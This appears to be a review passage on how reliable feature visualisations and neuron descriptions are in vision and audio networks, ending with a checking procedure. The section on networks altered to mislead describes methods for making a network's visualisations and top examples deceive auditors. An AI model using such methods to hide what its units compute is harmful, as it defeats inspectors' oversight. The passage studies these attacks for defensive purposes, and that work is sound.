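A larger network has more units, so each unit might represent one clear feature. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea with Borowski and colleagues' task. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, they chose 84 units at random and had 30 people judge each unit.

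With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine networks. They helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for a standard one, which fits the finding that adversarial training makes model metamers easier to recognise.

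The method for making synthetic images was originally tuned for GoogLeNet, which could put the other networks at a disadvantage. To limit this, the researchers set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term automatically for each network. But there is no generally accepted method for vision transformers, so the comparison is least certain for them.

The most informative result came from making the task slightly harder. For two networks, the researchers replaced the photographs that activated the unit most with ones from the 99th percentile of activations, and made the low end correspondingly less extreme. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance, and accuracy with real references also dropped sharply. The reference images, which had not changed, gave people a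 fair idea of the inputs that activate the unit most, but little idea of how it responds to photographs just below that level.

This matters for practical uses of the pictures, because a network in ordinary use rarely receives one of the ImageNet images that activate a unit most strongly. The claim "This unit detects dogs' faces" covers moderate activations as well as extreme ones, and the easy version of the task does not test whether it holds for the moderate ones.

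### Units with several triggers

Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for cats and 9 for cars, and stays near zero for everything else. Successful activation maximisation will produce an image of a cat, and the nine photographs that activate the unit most will probably all show cats. Someone who has seen either the image or the photographs would predict almost no response to a car, although the response can reach 9. If the unit instead adds up the evidence for cats and for cars, the image that maximises its activation will contain some of both. A viewer may then look for a theme common to both, even though the unit would respond strongly to either one alone.

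A single picture cannot show that a unit has several alternative triggers. Methods that produce several pictures per unit help if they find all the triggers, but they don't show whether any are missing.

Such units are commonly called polysemantic, the term used in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024). The easy version of the prediction task can hide that a unit is polysemantic, because its references and its high-activation photograph come from the same extreme. For this unit, they would all show cats, and participants would do well. At the 99th percentile, cars would start to appear.

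Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether units with several triggers could explain the drop in accuracy in their 2023 study. They plotted a histogram of the units' activations over the whole dataset and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, from which they inferred that the harder photographs excite a unit in the same way as the extreme ones. But the histogram does not show what caused each activation. If a unit's activations range from 0 to 10 for cats and from 0 to 9 for cars, the two groups can overlap to form a single hump. Several triggers could therefore still explain the drop.

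One response is to visualise combinations of units. Suppose that cats give two units the values 1 and 1 before the ReLU, while cars give them 1 and −1. The first unit can't distinguish cats from cars, but the sum of the two units is 2 for cats and 0 for cars. Maximising the sum would produce a picture of a cat with no car features. Bareeva and colleagues explain that recent work often defines features as combinations of this kind, called directions, instead of as units. The human experiments described above all tested single units or feature maps, so they don't show how well pictures of directions would do.

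### Networks altered to mislead

A visualisation can also mislead because someone has tampered with the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that they classify photographs almost as before but produce whatever visualisations the researchers choose. They consider such tampering rarely plausible in practice, but their networks show that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its ordinary behaviour.

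Their first method adds a small circuit to Inception V1. Let F be the value of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. An added classifier, E, outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is an image from activation maximisation, including the noise at the start. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

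A = B + C

When k = 100, a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A is 8, the same as the feather unit F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and the ascent produces a doughnut. Adding this circuit to every unit of the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E is right 99.5% of the time. In another version, the researchers replaced D with a fixed pattern so that the units' visualisations showed the Mona Lisa.

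Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph, so they added filters with a bias low enough that the filters output zero for every photograph. For example, if an added filter's response before the bias is 10 for the strongest photograph and 40 for a synthetic image, a bias of −10 reduces these to 0 and 30. The added filters then dominate the gradient ascent. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualisations after the change, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

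Anyone inspecting the network's structure would notice such additions. Bareeva and colleagues avoid them by adjusting the existing weights. They assume the attacker knows where the ascent will start, and they reshape the unit's response along the path from that point to a chosen image. At any point q on this path, they train the unit to have the gradient γ(t − q), where t is the target image and γ is a constant. A step of size ε then covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second term in the training keeps the network's activations on real images close to their old values.

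The proof that the ascent reaches the target applies only to plain gradient ascent, but in experiments the method also worked with the usual random transformations, though less precisely. A small network reproduced the target image almost perfectly, while a ResNet-50 showed the target's eyes, fur and colours but not its layout.

### Showing real and synthetic images together

Defenders of synthetic images usually argue that they should not be viewed alone. Olah and colleagues recommend combining them with dataset examples, and Geirhos and colleagues agree. The combination should at least reveal the mismatch in the feather unit above, since the photographs that activate it most strongly would show feathers and its synthetic image would show a doughnut.

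It is less clear that combining photographs with synthetic images helps when the network has not been altered to make its visualisations misleading. In a 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images as references did no better than those who saw only one kind.

Combining dataset images with synthetic ones also doesn't protect against every kind of tampering. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that an attacker can change which dataset images excite a unit most. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, then changed the top dataset images and the synthetic images at once. They adjusted the weights so that a few target images, and everything close to them, strongly excite all the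 channels of a layer. In AlexNet, most channels of the layer ended up with the same top dataset images and very similar synthetic images, so the two kinds of image could agree and both be misleading.

In that experiment, a fifth-layer channel's top photographs changed, but its overall ranking of the photographs changed relatively little. The top of the ranking is a tiny part of a unit's behaviour, so it can change without much else changing. The harder prediction task revealed the same weakness.

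Tampering is a concern for outside inspectors, but not for researchers studying networks they trained themselves. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures are not a reliable tool for auditing someone else's network. That conclusion may be too strong if inspectors know which attack to expect, because Bareeva and colleagues report that a simple defence recovers what a manipulated unit really responds to.

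### How an unaltered network processes its own visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in a normal Inception V1. They synthesised an image for each class unit in the last layer, fed it back into the network and measured how closely the activations in every earlier layer matched those for real photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between two photographs of different classes.

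Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, a synthetic cat resembled photographs of cats no more than it resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how a network processes natural images.

The experiment shows that a synthetic image reaches its class unit by a different route, but not that the image misrepresents what the unit responds to. A line drawing of a cat might also activate most layers differently from photographs, yet still show a viewer that the unit detects cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, and object mainly that the mismatch extends to layers that respond to parts of objects. Anyone who uses a class picture to explain what happens in those layers should run this check first. The published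 result covers only class units and one way of making the images, so it leaves open whether the same is true of hidden units.

### What a maximum can guarantee

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose a user has the images that give a unit its highest and lowest possible activations, and knows that these are 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image is then never wrong by more than 5. They prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error if the function the unit computes could be any neural network, even a trained one. For every such function, another has the same two extreme images but differs enough elsewhere that the user must predict badly for at least one of the two functions. The user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

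Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to other inputs, even when both are simple weighted sums. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and two units that compute 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units reach their maximum, 1, at (1, 1) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the input (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

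This example depends on the constraint placed on the image. If the norm is fixed at 1 instead, the best inputs are about (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second, so they distinguish the two units. Activation maximisation with a fixed norm can therefore recover a first-layer filter, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee for weighted sums when pixel values are limited to a fixed range.

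A guarantee has to hold for the worst case, and trained networks may behave much better than that. The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment shows that the pictures often help. But the theorem shows that one can't assume a good enough picture must be informative. One has to check each time, or know something more about the unit, such as a limit on how quickly its activation can change between similar images.

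### Describing audio neurons from recordings

Studies of audio networks in this area mostly skip the visualisation. They run many recordings through a network and look for a property shared by the recordings that activate a unit. This gives a description of the unit that can be tested on new recordings.

Slizovskaia and colleagues compared the activations of three music networks with established formulas for describing sound. For early layers, they used harmonic-percussive separation, which splits a spectrogram into sustained notes and drum-like sounds, and chromagrams, which show the strength of each of the twelve pitch classes over time. Pooling shrinks the feature maps and padding shifts them slightly, so the researchers matched the images using SIFT, a technique that tolerates changes in size and position. Several first-layer maps of a network called VGGish resembled the harmonic or percussive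 part of the sound, but the second layer had no strong match.

In deeper layers, single neurons were compared with loudness and with onset rate, the number of sounds that start per second. One neuron in a layer of 4,096 had a correlation of 0.76 with loudness. That is high, but it is the highest among thousands of neurons, and a few will correlate with almost any property if enough are searched. Loud recordings may also differ from quiet ones in instrument or style. Changing the volume of one recording and checking whether the neuron's activation changes with it would test the description much more directly.

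Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, searched for neurons that respond to particular classes of sound. They used a transformer that had learned from spectrograms without labels and has 36,864 neurons in 12 layers. For each neuron, they counted the share of clips in each class that gave a positive activation, divided these shares by their total to get p₁, p₂ and so on, and computed the entropy

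H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Low entropy means that a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few classes. A neuron that is active for 80% of classical clips, 10% of jazz, 5% of pop and 5% of rock has an entropy of 0.71, compared with 1.39 for one that is equally active for all four genres. A neuron active a tenth as often in each genre would also have an entropy of 0.71, so the researchers excluded rarely active neurons. They kept the 1% or 2% of neurons with the lowest entropy and looked among these for high activity in a particular class.

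On eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds, almost every class had such neurons. An otherwise identical network trained with labels had about half as many. Some neurons responded to the same property in different collections, such as a female voice or a high octave. The neurons for trains in one collection overlapped more with those for wind than with those for trains in another collection, perhaps because many train recordings contain wind. A listener who heard only the top clips could just as easily name the wrong sound.

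Kawamura and colleagues then set the outputs of some neurons to zero and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier. Switching off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered the accuracy for those two emotions but changed it little for the others. Switching off 22 randomly chosen neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. This is good evidence that the shared neurons contribute to recognising anger and happiness.

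The result for music is harder to interpret. The intact system recognised classical music and jazz perfectly. Switching off the 26 neurons shared by these genres improved the accuracy for country and pop, and the researchers mention no loss for classical or jazz. They suggest that the system had relied too heavily on these neurons and so misclassified some country and pop clips. The neurons affect the output, but the system can apparently recognise classical music and jazz without them. A stricter control for both experiments would switch off other neurons that are equally active on the same clips, since switching off a silent neuron changes nothing.

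Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, came closest to testing descriptions as predictions. Their small classifiers take 57 measurements of each three-second clip, such as tempo and average loudness, instead of a spectrogram. They turned extreme measurements into words, labelling clips in the quietest quarter "soft", for example. For each of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, they collected the clips that produced at least 60% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then searched for a combination of words that fit the first group but not the second.

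A description counted as confirmed only if at least half of the new clips that fit it excited the neuron strongly. A statistical test on further clips checked whether activations were higher for clips that fit the description than for clips that didn't.

| | Music genres | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 94% | 81% |
| Neurons examined | 32 | 32, of which four were never active |
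| Descriptions that passed the first check | 9 | 10 |
| Descriptions that also passed the second | 7 | 9 |

The best description in the genre network was "noisy and soft", and 80% of the new clips that fitted it excited the neuron. But the test is weak because each of these percentages comes from only ten clips. It can easily miss a second trigger. If 5% of the clips that don't fit a description also excite the neuron, a random sample of ten non-fitting clips will include none that excite it about 60% of the time. Two neurons also received the same description, "pure and soft", which therefore doesn't distinguish them.

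No listeners took part. The words come from the same measurements the classifier receives, and Das and Hitzler call them proxies for what people hear. Still, most of the neurons had no description that passed both checks, even though the network was simple and the new clips contained the same kinds of sound. This is a warning to anyone who plans to name every feature map of a large network by ear.

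### A checking procedure

Suppose activation maximisation on a spectrogram network produces a rising whistle, and the proposed description is "this unit responds to rising pitch". Five checks can show whether the description deserves any trust, though some have much better published support than others.

1. Play the real recordings that excite the unit most, and some that excite it least. If the strongest recordings contain no rising pitch, the description is probably wrong or incomplete. Borowski and colleagues' results support this step for images, where real examples helped people more than synthetic ones and adding weak examples tended to help as well. There is no comparable test for sound.

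2. Repeat the ascent from other random starts, and from a few real recordings that hardly excite the unit. A different result may reveal another trigger. Agreement is weaker evidence. Published work supports this step only in part. Several image studies compared different starts, but did not test whether agreement makes a description more accurate. Bareeva and colleagues' attack depends on knowing where the ascent begins, so an unusual start may also help against tampering.

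3. Write the description down, then use it to predict the unit's response to recordings that played no part in finding it. Include moderate activations as well as extreme ones. In a listening test, people could hear the synthesised sound and choose which of two new clips excites the unit more, while a second group makes the same choices without hearing it. About 20 independent trials are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from guessing, but 60% needs about 200. This step has the best support for images. For sound, Das and Hitzler tested verbal descriptions in this way, but not synthesised sounds. Soomro and colleagues' listeners rated how clear the synthesised speech was, which is a different question.

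4. Convert the synthesised spectrogram to audio and measure how much of the activation remains when the network receives the finished sound. This check follows from the way spectrograms work, but it has no published test behind it.

5. Set the unit to zero and see which predictions change, then do the same with other units that are equally active on the same clips. If recordings with rising pitch suffer most, the network uses the unit for them. Kawamura and colleagues' experiments support this step for groups of 22 and 26 neurons in a transformer. A single unit may have no visible effect because others do the same job, so an unchanged output doesn't refute the description.
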